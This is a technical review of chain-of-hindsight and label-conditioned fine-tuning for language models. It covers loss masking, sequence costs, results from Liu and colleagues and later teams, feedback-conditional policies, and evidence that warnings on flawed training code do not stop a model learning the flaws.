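There is conflicting evidence about whether Liu and colleagues computed the loss on both answers or only on the last one. In an earlier version of the abstract, they wrote that they fine-tuned the model to predict the most preferred output, which fits a loss on only the last answer, provided the liked answer comes last. But in the notes with their code, they describe training on single-answer records as a variant that does not predict a sequence of outputs. This implies that the full method does predict a sequence, and so computes the loss on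 both answers.

The chain-of-hindsight training program reads each record's list of fields from the data file, so the mask can differ between records. In data loaders of this design, only fields outside square brackets count toward the loss. Whether the prompt counts therefore depends on how the data-preparation script wrote the record. Anyone repeating the method can check the mask by tokenizing a few records and printing the tokens that count toward the loss.

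### When the disliked answer comes last

The choice of mask matters most in sequences that end with the disliked answer. The next table shows what the model learns to write from each kind of record, and the text that precedes that output. Every record starts with the prompt.

| Record | Both answers carry loss | Only the last answer carries loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liked answer alone | Canberra after "Good:" | Canberra after "Good:" |
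| Disliked answer alone | Sydney after "Bad:" | Sydney after "Bad:" |
| Disliked, then liked | Sydney after "Bad:"; Canberra after the Sydney answer and "Good:" | Canberra after the Sydney answer and "Good:" |
| Liked, then disliked | Canberra after "Good:"; Sydney after the Canberra answer and "Bad:" | Sydney after the Canberra answer and "Bad:" |

If the loss covers only the last answer, a sequence that ends with the disliked answer doesn't train the model to write good answers. The good answer, Canberra, serves only as context, and the model is trained to follow it with a bad one, "The capital is Sydney", after the label "Bad:".

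If the training data contained only two-answer records, this mask would also leave the model with no examples of writing a good answer when "Good:" directly follows the prompt, which is the situation that matters most in use. Records ending with the liked answer would train the model to write it only after a disliked one, and records in the other order would train it to write only the disliked answer. The single-answer records in the released code fix this, so a developer who puts loss on the last answer alone should keep them. It would also make sense to drop the records that end with the disliked answer, or at least to use fewer of them.

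When the loss is computed on both answers, half of the record types train the model to write a good answer directly after the prompt and "Good:". However, every record containing a disliked answer also trains the model to write that answer. Only the label then keeps disliked answers out of ordinary replies, and this doesn't always work.

As a compromise, the developer can use both orders but compute the loss only on the liked answers, although the released code has no named option for this. The disliked answers then serve only as context, and the model is never trained to generate them. When the liked answer comes first, the disliked answer comes too late to affect the loss, so the example amounts to ordinary SFT with a label. All the extra information comes from the sequences with the disliked answer first.

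For someone following the published method, the most defensible choice is to compute the loss on both answers but not on the prompt or the feedback text. This matches both Liu and colleagues' clearest statement about the mask and the notes on their code. It also gives the model more training on answers that follow "Good:" in the position where the label will be used. But a developer has a good reason to mask disliked answers that would be harmful if the model repeated them.

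### Setting the mask in ordinary training software

Most fine-tuning software expects one prompt and one answer. The *Dataset Format Reference* for Levanter, a library for training language models, describes a format for single questions that joins the prompt and answer and by default excludes the prompt from the loss. NVIDIA documents a loader that does the same by replacing the target for each prompt token with -100, which the standard loss function ignores.

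A format with a single boundary between prompt and answer works if the loss is computed only on the last answer. The developer puts everything up to and including "Good:" in the prompt field and the liked answer in the answer field. This format doesn't work if the loss is computed on both answers, because the masked label "Good:" falls between them.

The AI chip maker Cerebras documents a more flexible format, in which each stretch of text has its own zero or one. The Australian example would look like this:

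```
("What is the capital of Australia?", 0)
("Bad:",                              0)
("The capital is Sydney.",            1)
("Good:",                             0)
("The capital is Canberra.",          1)
```

Setting the third line's value to zero limits the loss to the last answer. Cerebras lets users divide the text this way in its fine-tuning mode but not in its pretraining mode.

If the software allows only one boundary, a developer can get the same effect with two records. The first has the prompt and "Bad:" in its prompt field and the Sydney answer in its answer field. The second has everything through "Good:" in its prompt field and the Canberra answer in its answer field. The model predicts each answer from the same text as in the single sequence, so the log-probabilities are identical. However, the model has to process the prompt and the disliked answer twice.

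A mask can also be off by one position. At each step the model reads one token and predicts the next, so the mask value has to belong to the token being predicted. If a program attaches it to the token being read, the model isn't trained to predict the first token of each answer, but is trained to predict the token after the answer. When the liked answer comes first, that token is the start of "Bad:", so the model is trained to begin the feedback text that the mask was supposed to exclude. The overall loss may still look normal.

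### The cost in length

Putting two answers in one sequence makes it longer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 200 and each label has 5. Ordinary SFT on the liked answer uses 300 tokens, and a two-answer sequence uses 510, or 1.7 times as many. Separate labelled examples for the two answers would use 610, which is 100 more than the two-answer sequence, because the prompt would appear twice.

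The total rises to 1,630 tokens per ranked pair when a developer makes all four kinds of record, with two single-answer records of 305 tokens each and two sequences of 510 each. That is more than five times as many tokens as SFT on the liked answer requires. A fair comparison between the two methods has to allow for this, since SFT could train on more prompts or for longer with the same computing.

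Long sequences may exceed the maximum length, which defaults to 1,024 tokens in the released code. Two answers of 500 tokens, with the same prompt and labels, need 1,110. If the disliked answer comes first and the software cuts off the excess, the sequence keeps all of the bad answer but loses the last 86 tokens of the good one, along with the stop token. Reasoning models' answers can run to thousands of tokens, so a chain of several attempts quickly becomes impractical.

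Dialogue data needs some care for the same reason. Another of the three datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, consists of pairs of conversations between a person and a model. The two conversations in a pair may be the same up to the last reply. If the shared part has 600 tokens and each final reply has 100, writing out both conversations in full takes 1,400 tokens before any labels are added, compared with 800 if the shared part is written once, as the prompt.

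Some data loaders also join records end to end and cut the stream every 1,024 tokens. A cut would fall inside about half of the 510-token sequences. The piece after the cut could start in the middle of a disliked answer, and the model would learn to write that text without seeing the question or the label "Bad:". Levanter avoids this by packing examples into a sequence only if they fit whole. With a loader that cuts the stream, the developer can pad each sequence to the full length, which wastes some computing.

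### Hiding past tokens to discourage copying

Showing the model one answer before it predicts another makes the second easier to predict. But the two answers are often very similar, as in the Helpful and Harmless data, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model can copy from the first without learning the task.

The Australian example shows how copying weakens training. If "The capital is" were a single token, the model might give it a probability of 0.2 after the question alone, but 0.95 after reading "Bad: The capital is Sydney. Good:", because it has just seen the same words. The gradient on the token's logit has a size of one minus this probability, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.05, a sixteenth of what it was. The loss is low, but the model learns very little about how to begin an answer with nothing to copy, as it must in use.

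To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hide between 0% and 5% of past tokens during training. The model can't read a hidden token when making later predictions, but it can still read a loss-masked token, which it just isn't trained to predict. An earlier pretraining method hid tokens in much the same way to stop the model from relying too heavily on the most recent text.

The effect on copying is probably modest. If the hidden share is spread evenly between 0% and 5%, the token that the model would copy is missing 2.5% of the time on average. If the probability of "The capital is" drops back to 0.2 in those cases, the average push becomes 0.975 × 0.05 + 0.025 × 0.8, or about 0.07. This is slightly better than 0.05 but far below the 0.8 that the same words would get in a record with the liked answer alone. In practice, the model can often predict one hidden word from its neighbours,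 which weakens the effect further.

Single-answer records protect against copying better than hiding tokens does, because they contain no other answer to copy. Hiding tokens matters more if the developer uses only two-answer sequences, and more still if loss is computed only on the last answer, because every answer the model is trained on then follows another one it could copy.

A developer can check for the effect of leaving out both protections by measuring the loss on held-out liked answers with and without the disliked answer in front. Only the loss without it reflects how the model will be used. If training greatly lowers the loss with the disliked answer in front but hardly changes the loss without it, the model has learned to edit or copy the answer in front of it.

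Hiding tokens carries a small risk because the program can also hide the feedback text. If "Bad:" is one token and the program hides it, the model learns to write the disliked answer after a prompt that appears unlabelled. A longer label such as "A bad answer is" is safer because some of it usually stays visible. The developer could also exempt the labels from hiding.

The program may not hide any tokens unless the user sets a rate, so this is worth checking. The sample training commands in the released code don't set one, and at least one implementation for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained, sets both the minimum and maximum share of hidden tokens to zero by default.

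### Mixing in pretraining text

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for everything else it writes, so training on thousands of examples in an unusual format, many containing poor answers, could make it worse at ordinary text.

Like He and Glass, Liu and colleagues therefore keep up some ordinary training. They add a second term to the loss, which rewards the model for predicting pretraining text. They used batches of 512 for the feedback data and 2,048 for the pretraining text, with a weight of 1.5 setting the relative strength of the two. If the weight multiplies the pretraining term, as in the RLHF work whose approach they followed, the combined loss is:

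total loss = loss on feedback sequences + 1.5 × loss on pretraining text

Suppose the feedback loss is 0.6 and the pretraining loss is 2.4, with a weight of 1.5 on the pretraining loss. The total is 0.6 + 1.5 × 2.4 = 4.2. If a training step lowers the feedback loss by 0.1 but raises the pretraining loss by 0.1, the total rises by 0.05. The pretraining term therefore penalises updates that improve predictions on feedback sequences but worsen predictions on ordinary text by the same amount. Without that term, the same step would lower the total by 0.1.

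If the program averages each loss term over its own batch, the weight sets the pretraining term's relative strength. Using four times as much pretraining text doesn't make that term four times as strong, but it makes the average less noisy and the step require more computation. With sequences of 1,024 tokens in both batches, one step would process about 0.5 million tokens of feedback data and 2.1 million tokens of pretraining text. The pretraining text would then take four fifths of the computation, far more than putting a second answer in each sequence would add.

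Liu and colleagues used the same extra term for the methods they compared with chain of hindsight. Otherwise, a model might have won the comparison because it had kept more of its original abilities, which is unrelated to the disliked answers. Developers running their own comparison can avoid this problem by using the term in every run or in none.

The sample command in the released code takes its pretraining text from C4, a large public collection of web pages, and uses C4's validation split for testing. A rising loss on that held-out text is the most direct sign that the model is losing general ability, and the developer can respond by increasing the weight on the pretraining loss or training for fewer steps. If the held-out loss stays flat but the model barely responds to the labels, the weight may be too high.

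The same command sets the sequence length to 4 tokens and the batch size to 2, and Liu and colleagues tell users to change both to suit their hardware. Their stated defaults are 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 256. Running the command as written would cut the training data into four-token pieces, too short to hold a question, let alone two labelled answers.

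## Judging the chain-of-hindsight results

In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, labellers preferred the outputs of chain of hindsight (CoH) to those of every other method tested, including RLHF. Two teams that later tried CoH on different models got lower scores from it than from ordinary SFT. How much to trust each result depends mostly on how well the team set up the methods it compared with its own.

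### Models, data and labellers

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-J and models from OPT, an open family that comes in several sizes. They pooled three sets of human comparisons (WebGPT's answers, the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and summaries of Reddit posts), sampling from each in proportion to its size. They tested the models on summaries and dialogues, but not on WebGPT-style answers.

"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" compares chain of hindsight (CoH) with the pretrained model and with four other ways of training that model further: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on liked answers; conditional SFT, the paper's name for conditional training; SFT with an unlikelihood penalty on disliked answers; and RLHF with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time.

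The 75 labellers, hired through an outside platform, compared an output from CoH with one from another method and picked the better one or declared a tie. They judged summaries on accuracy (whether the facts match the post), coherence (whether the summary reads well on its own) and coverage (whether it includes the important points). They judged dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness.

To save money, Liu and colleagues made the dialogues from existing conversations, keeping the person's messages and replacing the model's replies with new ones. If the original model had asked "Which city?" and the person had answered "Perth", a new model that hadn't asked would still get "Perth" as the next message. These mismatches affect every method, and they may help explain why ties were more common for dialogues than for summaries.

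The table gives the average percentage of judgements for each outcome.

| CoH compared with | Summaries: CoH better | Summaries: tie | Summaries: other better | Dialogues: CoH better | Dialogues: tie | Dialogues: other better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 22.1 |
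| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 17.0 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 23.4 |

CoH had a solid but not overwhelming lead over both SFT and RLHF. Excluding ties, labellers chose its summary over SFT's 61% of the time and over RLHF's 60% of the time.

Length may account for some of CoH's lead. In three of the examples Liu and colleagues print, the pretrained model's summaries have 38, 16 and 37 words, and CoH's have 47, 52 and 98. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and CoH led RLHF by 20.3 points on coverage but only 6.9 on accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't report average lengths or correct for them, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain if the summaries were equally long.

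### The chain and the disliked answers

CoH differs from SFT mainly by training on disliked answers and by putting several answers in one sequence. Conditional SFT does only the first, so comparing it with SFT and with CoH gives a rough test of each difference.

CoH led conditional SFT by 12.7 points on summaries and 14.7 on dialogues. Both methods train on labelled disliked answers, so this lead can't be due to those answers alone. It is evidence that the chain helps, where the model reads one judged answer before it writes the next.

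The wording of the labels may also have contributed. CoH used varied phrases such as "a good summary is:", and Liu and colleagues tested how much these helped by training another CoH model with bare good and bad labels. In their table, labellers preferred summaries from the model trained with varied phrases 15.1% of the time and those from the bare-label model 10.6%, with the other 74.3% tied. Their text gives 14.1% and 11.6% instead. Both pairs add up to 25.7%, so the tie rate is consistent with either.

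Switching to bare labels cut CoH's lead over RLHF from 14.5 points to 10.3, although the three percentages for bare labels add up to 101. The wording therefore seems to account for 2 to 5 points. If conditional SFT used bare labels, roughly 8 to 10 points of the lead on summaries would come from the chain itself, or from any extra training that came with the longer sequences.

The closest test of how much the disliked answers help is a comparison of SFT with conditional SFT. The labellers never compared these two directly, but they compared each with CoH. On summaries, CoH led SFT by 15.8 points and conditional SFT by 12.7, which suggests that conditional SFT was slightly better than SFT. On dialogues, the leads were 20.3 and 14.7 points.

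These differences of 3.1 and 5.6 points are small, and Liu and colleagues give neither error margins nor the number of pairs judged. If each comparison had 1,000 independent judgements, the difference on summaries would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference on dialogues would be 1.7 times its standard error, which is at best weak evidence of a real difference.

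Even a reliable difference between conditional SFT and SFT would be hard to interpret, because conditional SFT learns from two answers per prompt and SFT from only one. Conditional SFT might do better just because it sees more text of the right kind. The human evaluation is therefore stronger evidence for the chain than for training on disliked answers.

### How strong the competing methods were

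SFT with unlikelihood was the worst of the trained models. On summaries, CoH led it by 40.3 points and led the pretrained model by 37.6, so adding the unlikelihood penalty apparently erased everything SFT had gained, probably by suppressing words that good answers also need.

Setting the weight of the unlikelihood penalty to zero turns the method into SFT, so a search that included very small weights and selected for what labellers like should have found a model about as good as SFT. Liu and colleagues write that they carefully tuned all the baselines, but their list of hyperparameters doesn't include the weight they used. The result shows that a badly set penalty does great harm, but it's poor evidence against unlikelihood in general.

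The RLHF baseline raises similar doubts. Liu and colleagues report tuning both PPO and the reward model to get the best possible results, yet CoH's lead over RLHF on summaries was only 1.3 points smaller than its lead over SFT. RLHF did no better than conditional SFT on summaries and only about a point better on dialogues. Either attaching labels to answers works about as well as a full reinforcement learning pipeline, or this pipeline was not a strong one.

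*Direct Preference Optimization* also trained GPT-J to summarise Reddit posts, so its results offer an outside comparison. PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 57% of the time, and DPO's 61%. In a separate evaluation, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

DPO's 58% and CoH's 60% against RLHF do not show that CoH matches DPO, because each method was compared with a different PPO model, and a weaker model is easier to beat. Liu and colleagues did not have labellers compare CoH with the reference summaries, which would have given the two studies a common baseline. They also did not compare CoH with DPO, although their paper appeared at ICLR in May 2024, a year after DPO.

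### What the automatic scores measure

CoH also came first on two automatic tests. The summarization test used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, in this case one by the post's writer. RLHF came second, with conditional SFT close behind. ROUGE is easy to run and repeatable, but a good summary can score poorly if it uses different words from the reference.

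In the dialogue test, Liu and colleagues counted how often each model identified the conversation that people had preferred in pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. They call this measure accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether replies are true. The usual way to get such a choice from a language model is to compare the log-likelihoods it assigns to the two texts and take the higher. Under this method, a model that gives the preferred conversation -200 and the other -210 gets the pair right, even if it would never write anything like either.

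Conditional SFT beat SFT on this test, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the negative examples. But the test measures how well a model tells liked dialogues from disliked ones, which is close to what training on labelled examples teaches. SFT uses only the liked dialogues, so it gives the model no practice at making this distinction. The gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes better replies.

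Adding unlikelihood to SFT lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty hurts the model's ability to generate text, but the model generates nothing in this test. Lowering the probability of disliked replies should make them easier to tell from liked ones, so the drop in accuracy is another hint that something was wrong with the penalty's settings.

### Size, general ability and a comparison with Koala

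On summaries, CoH was slightly worse than the SFT baselines for the smaller models and better than both SFT and RLHF for the larger ones. This is likely because the model has to understand what the labels mean and notice how two answers differ, which small models do poorly. That is a reason to try plain SFT first when training a small model.

Liu and colleagues also checked for an alignment tax, a loss of general ability from fine-tuning on preferences. They tested the model on 22 standard tasks, giving it no examples, one example or a few.

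| Examples in the prompt | GPT-J | SFT | CoH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.60 | 40.54 | 40.95 |
| One | 42.53 | 42.53 | 43.14 |
| A few | 39.38 | 39.59 | 39.98 |

"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the average score while chain of hindsight raised it. However, SFT lowered the average only when the prompt contained no examples, and then by 0.06 points. With a few examples, SFT raised it by 0.21 points. The GPT-J scores came from that model's original developers, so small differences from them could reflect a different test set-up.

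CoH's advantage over SFT is also narrow. Without examples in the prompt, about two thirds of it comes from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model knows what a pronoun refers to. SFT scored 36.9% on it and CoH 42.8%. The task has only two possible answers, so both did worse than guessing. The table does show that neither method did noticeable damage, as one would hope when both also trained on a large amount of pretraining text.

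When Liu and colleagues asked each model to improve its own summaries, the chain-of-hindsight (CoH) model's ROUGE scores rose over three attempts, while the RLHF model's did not. The request matches CoH's training format, and the RLHF model wasn't trained on anything similar, so the experiment demonstrates a useful skill but isn't a fair comparison.

The last comparison was with Koala, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's open model LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Those conversations are of much higher quality than the answers in the three preference datasets. Labellers nevertheless rated a model trained with CoH on only the preference datasets about as highly as Koala, and rated models trained with SFT and conditional SFT on the same datasets much lower. A model trained with CoH on both the conversations and the preference datasets did slightly better than Koala.

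This is arguably the most impressive result in the paper, because the test questions came from the same source as Koala's training data, which should have favoured Koala. The result again favours the chain over labels alone. Finding out how much the disliked answers contributed would require a run of CoH on liked answers only, each with its label, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Results from other teams

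Later papers have used CoH as a baseline for their own methods. In the first of these, *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data. They scored the replies with a reward model not used in training and with BLEU, which, like ROUGE, measures overlap with a reference text.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA already trained to follow instructions. For each of 17,333 prompts, they paired one of Alpaca's poor answers with a version that ChatGPT had improved with small edits. They also used a reward model, on a different scale.

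| Method | Song and colleagues: reward | Song and colleagues: BLEU | Guo and colleagues: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.94 | 13.13 | 3.96 |
| SFT | 48.83 | 21.80 | 4.56 |
| CoH | 45.00 | 24.06 | 4.24 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 21.19 | 4.06 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 22.62 | 4.23 |

CoH improved on the starting model in both studies, but its reward was lower than SFT's. It did clearly worse than DPO in the first study and tied with it in the second. When Song and colleagues added a third answer to each prompt, from either Alpaca or ChatGPT, CoH still had the lowest reward of all the trained models. The ChatGPT answers did raise its reward from 45.00 to 55.58, more than any change of method in the table would have.

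CoH's replies had a high BLEU score, resembling the reference replies more than any other method's did, but received a low reward from the reward model. The liked and disliked replies in this dataset are often nearly alike, so a reply can come close to the reference wording and still lack whatever made people prefer the reference.

Most of the shortfall was in harmlessness. On the three sets of prompts about helpfulness, CoH scored between 0.5 and 2.3 points below SFT. On the harmlessness prompts it scored 45.47, compared with 55.96 for SFT and 51.16 for LLaMA before any fine-tuning, so by this measure CoH had made the model worse. We would expect this if training on disliked answers had taught the model to write harmful replies and the "good" label didn't fully prevent them. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they are a strong reason to test a CoH model on harmful requests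 before using it.

Some liked answers in this dataset are also poor. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which also used CoH as a baseline for LLaMA-7B, gives the example of someone asking how to make an omelette. The liked reply only asks what kind of omelette the person wants, and the disliked one remarks that making omelettes "involves both physical and social activity". A reward model gave both replies negative scores. Labelling the liked reply "good" teaches the model a low standard, though SFT would train on the same reply and should have the same problem. CLHA leaves such replies out of the SFT part of its loss.

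Guo and colleagues' set-up put CoH at a disadvantage. Their answer pairs differed by only about 39 edits on average, which encourages copying, yet they turned off the random hiding of past tokens because their dataset was small. They also left out the pretraining text. Liu and colleagues published no ablation of the hidden tokens, the pretraining text or the loss mask, so it is unknown how much these changes hurt CoH's performance.

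SFT had an advantage too. Guo and colleagues trained it for five passes through the data and kept the version with the highest reward on the test set, which inflates its score on that measure. The gap nearly disappears across all seven of their measures. CoH averaged 31.3 and SFT 31.1, both below the starting model, Alpaca, at 31.7, while DPO averaged 32.7. (Their table prints an average of 32.7 for CoH, but its individual scores average 31.3. The table seems to have swapped CoH's average with that of the method on the next line.)

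All of these teams were presenting their own methods and had little reason to spend time getting the best results from CoH. Liu and colleagues likewise had little reason to do so for RLHF and unlikelihood. The later studies' comparisons of SFT with CoH are therefore more trustworthy, since neither method was the team's own. SFT got higher reward both times, though the biased choice of SFT model weakens the second result.

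Reward models scored the later results, and Liu and colleagues' human labellers might have judged the same replies differently. Still, these results count against one hopeful reading of the original paper, that CoH helps more as models become more capable. If that were so, CoH should have done at least as well on LLaMA-7B, which is slightly larger than GPT-J and learned from more text, but it fell behind SFT. Neither the original study nor the later ones tested CoH on anything newer than the first LLaMA models of early 2023. Today's models of the same size are much better at following instructions, presumably including an instruction to write a good answer.

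## Labelling each output by itself, and whether the label contains the bad behaviour

Chain of hindsight puts two answers in one text, so it needs long sequences, a careful loss mask and some protection against copying. Conditional training avoids these requirements by making each answer a separate training example, with "Bad:" before the Sydney answer in one and "Good:" before the Canberra answer in another. The label can also come before the question. Training uses the ordinary loss, and the developer always supplies "Good:" when using the model.

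Liu and colleagues used this method as a baseline, and it did at best slightly better than SFT. But it is simple enough that we can calculate what a perfectly trained model would do with and without the label.

### What a label does to the probabilities

Suppose a developer samples answers from a reference model and a judge labels each one good or bad. Write r(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and g(y) for the probability that the judge calls that answer good. By Bayes' rule, the share of "Good:" examples that contain y is:

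p(y | good) = r(y) × g(y) / (the sum of r × g over all answers)

The ordinary loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its training data, so a model that learned perfectly would give answer y with this probability after "Good:".

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.2 and a bad one with probability 0.8, and the judge labels the good answer "good" 90% of the time and the bad one "good" 10% of the time. The probability of getting the good answer with a "good" label is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of getting the bad answer with that label is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The good answer's probability after "Good:" is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

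| Answer | Reference model | Judge says "good" | After "Good:" | After "Bad:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Bad | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The label multiplies the odds of the good answer by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. With a less reliable judge, who labels 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones "good", the label multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the probability of the good answer rises from 0.2 to 0.27. A good answer that the reference model almost never gives stays rare whatever the label. Even with the better judge, its probability would rise only from 0.001 to 0.009.

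The formula also implies that, in theory, the disliked answers add nothing to what the model does after "Good:". If the developer dropped every "Bad:" example and ran SFT on the rest, the shares among the remaining examples would be the same, and the good answer would again reach 0.69. The disliked answers can help only because real training is imperfect. With limited data, labelled bad answers may teach the model something about what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but they can also do harm if the model doesn't fully separate the two labels.

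The training also doesn't make bad answers rarer overall. In the example, 26% of the training texts are labelled "Good:" and 74% "Bad:", and averaging over the two labels in those proportions returns the good answer's probability to 0.2. The labels only sort the answers, so a model that ignored them would behave as it did before.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and connects it to RLHF. The probabilities after "Good:" maximise the average of log g(y), minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). In the example, leaving the reference model unchanged scores -1.86 on this objective. Always giving the good answer scores -1.71, because it drifts so far from the reference model. The 0.69 split scores -1.35,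 the highest possible. Conditional training therefore has the same target as RLHF with this particular reward and penalty, but doesn't need reinforcement learning.

### Earlier forms of the method

Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced one version in *Quark* (2022). They sampled text from a model, scored it with a reward function and sorted it into bins by score. Each bin had its own token, and they trained the model on the text with that token in front. They then sampled again with the best bin's token and repeated the process. The bins gave the label more than two levels, and the repetition let the model improve on its own earlier output.

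Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), changed the instruction instead of adding a token. If they asked for a correct answer and the model gave a wrong one, they rewrote the instruction to ask for a wrong answer, so that the output became an example of following instructions. The idea came from robotics, where a robot arm's failed attempt to reach a target can still be used as an example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

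In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues moved the labels into pretraining. They used automatic scorers to mark passages as good or bad, for example by toxicity, and put a matching token in front of each passage. Conditioning on the good token cut the rate of undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, and the models kept most of their abilities. Labelling from the start also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback. Developers have since put similar prefixes on agents' failed attempts.

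### Using written feedback as the label

A single score leaves out much of what a judge could say about an answer. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8. They use the judge's written comments as the label instead, and call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). They hope that a model trained on mixed comments can combine them, which SFT on filtered answers doesn't allow. If the model has seen answers described as "correct but long-winded" and others as "concise but wrong", it might respond well to "correct and concise", even though few training answers fit that description.

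The first stage is offline, meaning Luo and colleagues collected all the answers before training began. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction training, wrote eight answers to each problem. They dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a short review of each answer. Luo and colleagues put the review, between two special markers, before the problem and trained Qwen for one pass to predict the answer.

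The formula assumes that answers appear as often as the reference model produces them, and keeping one answer of each kind breaks that assumption. In the worked example, each answer would start with a probability of 0.5, and the same judge would raise the good one to 0.9 instead of 0.69.

In the second, online stage, the model generated its own training data. In each round of the mathematics training, the procedure took 2,048 problems, put a favourable review in front of each and sampled four answers. GPT-5-nano then reviewed the answers, and the model trained on each answer with the review it had received, even if that differed from the one requested. A muddled answer to a request for a clear, correct solution therefore became an example of a muddled answer, much as in the work by Zhang and colleagues.

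Repeating the process compounds the effect of the label. If the good answer has reached a probability of 0.69 after "Good:" and the judge is as reliable as before, another round multiplies its odds by 9 again, which raises the probability to 0.95.

Luo and colleagues compared FCP with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (SFT on only the correct answers) and with GRPO, which used the scores GPT-5-nano gave along with its reviews. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

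| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

In the offline stage, discarding wrong answers worked slightly better than labelling them. This fits the theory, in which the disliked answers give no advantage. Most of the gain in mathematics came from online training, where FCP and GRPO did about equally well. FCP's lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, since changing the batch sizes alone moved its average by 2.4 and 3.4 points in other runs. FCP led GRPO by 3.5 points on one set of university-level problems but trailed it by 5.8 points, or about two problems in thirty, on the 2025 AIME.

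The FCP experiments used a verifier, conversion to scores and data filtering to some extent, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as needing none of them. GPT-5-nano had the correct final answer when it wrote its reviews, the offline stage chose answers by correctness, and scores determined which reviews counted as favourable. The results show that written reviews can replace scores in the training step, but they don't show how well the method works when nobody knows the right answer.

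The model learned to use the reviews. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it got 68.5% right after a fully positive review and 17.1% after a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% before training. After a review that mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its solutions contained code. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored between 76% and 78% whatever the review, so the ability to follow reviews came from FCP. Luo and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers didn't limit the model's performance under positive reviews. But rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 69.2% on the same test, so the wrong answers brought no visible benefit on it.

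Reviews that praised brevity caused the clearest failure. When asked for concise answers, the model wrote shorter ones, GPT-5-nano labelled them concise, and training on them made the next answers shorter still. The loss became unstable, and average length kept falling until Luo and colleagues removed reviews about length. The same feedback loop that strengthens good answers also strengthens any other feature that the label rewards.

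Feedback in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm confused", helped less than the professional reviews. The average mathematics score was 32.8% with user-style feedback and 35.3% with reviews under the same settings, up from 27.0% for the untrained model. GPT-5-nano simulated these users too, and real ones might be less consistent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, adds that a model trained to follow critiques may follow them even when they are wrong.

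### Warnings inside the training text

A score of 17.1% after a negative review means the model can still behave badly when given a negative label. This is harmless only if the model does not behave badly without that label.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, reports a case where the label did not contain the bad behaviour. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. One version of the training data presented the flawed code as correct, and another attached warnings such as "DO NOT USE". He then asked each model for ordinary programs, such as database queries, and counted how many contained the flaws.

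| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references to flaws | 23.3% |
| Extra clean code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection. He doesn't state the sample size, but every rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. In that case, 23 of 30 outputs were flawed with warnings and 25 of 30 without. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to show that the rates are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of warnings runs from a decrease of about 27 points to an increase of about 14. But the rise from 5 flawed outputs to 23 is far too large to be chance, so the warnings clearly didn't prevent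 the model from learning the flaws.

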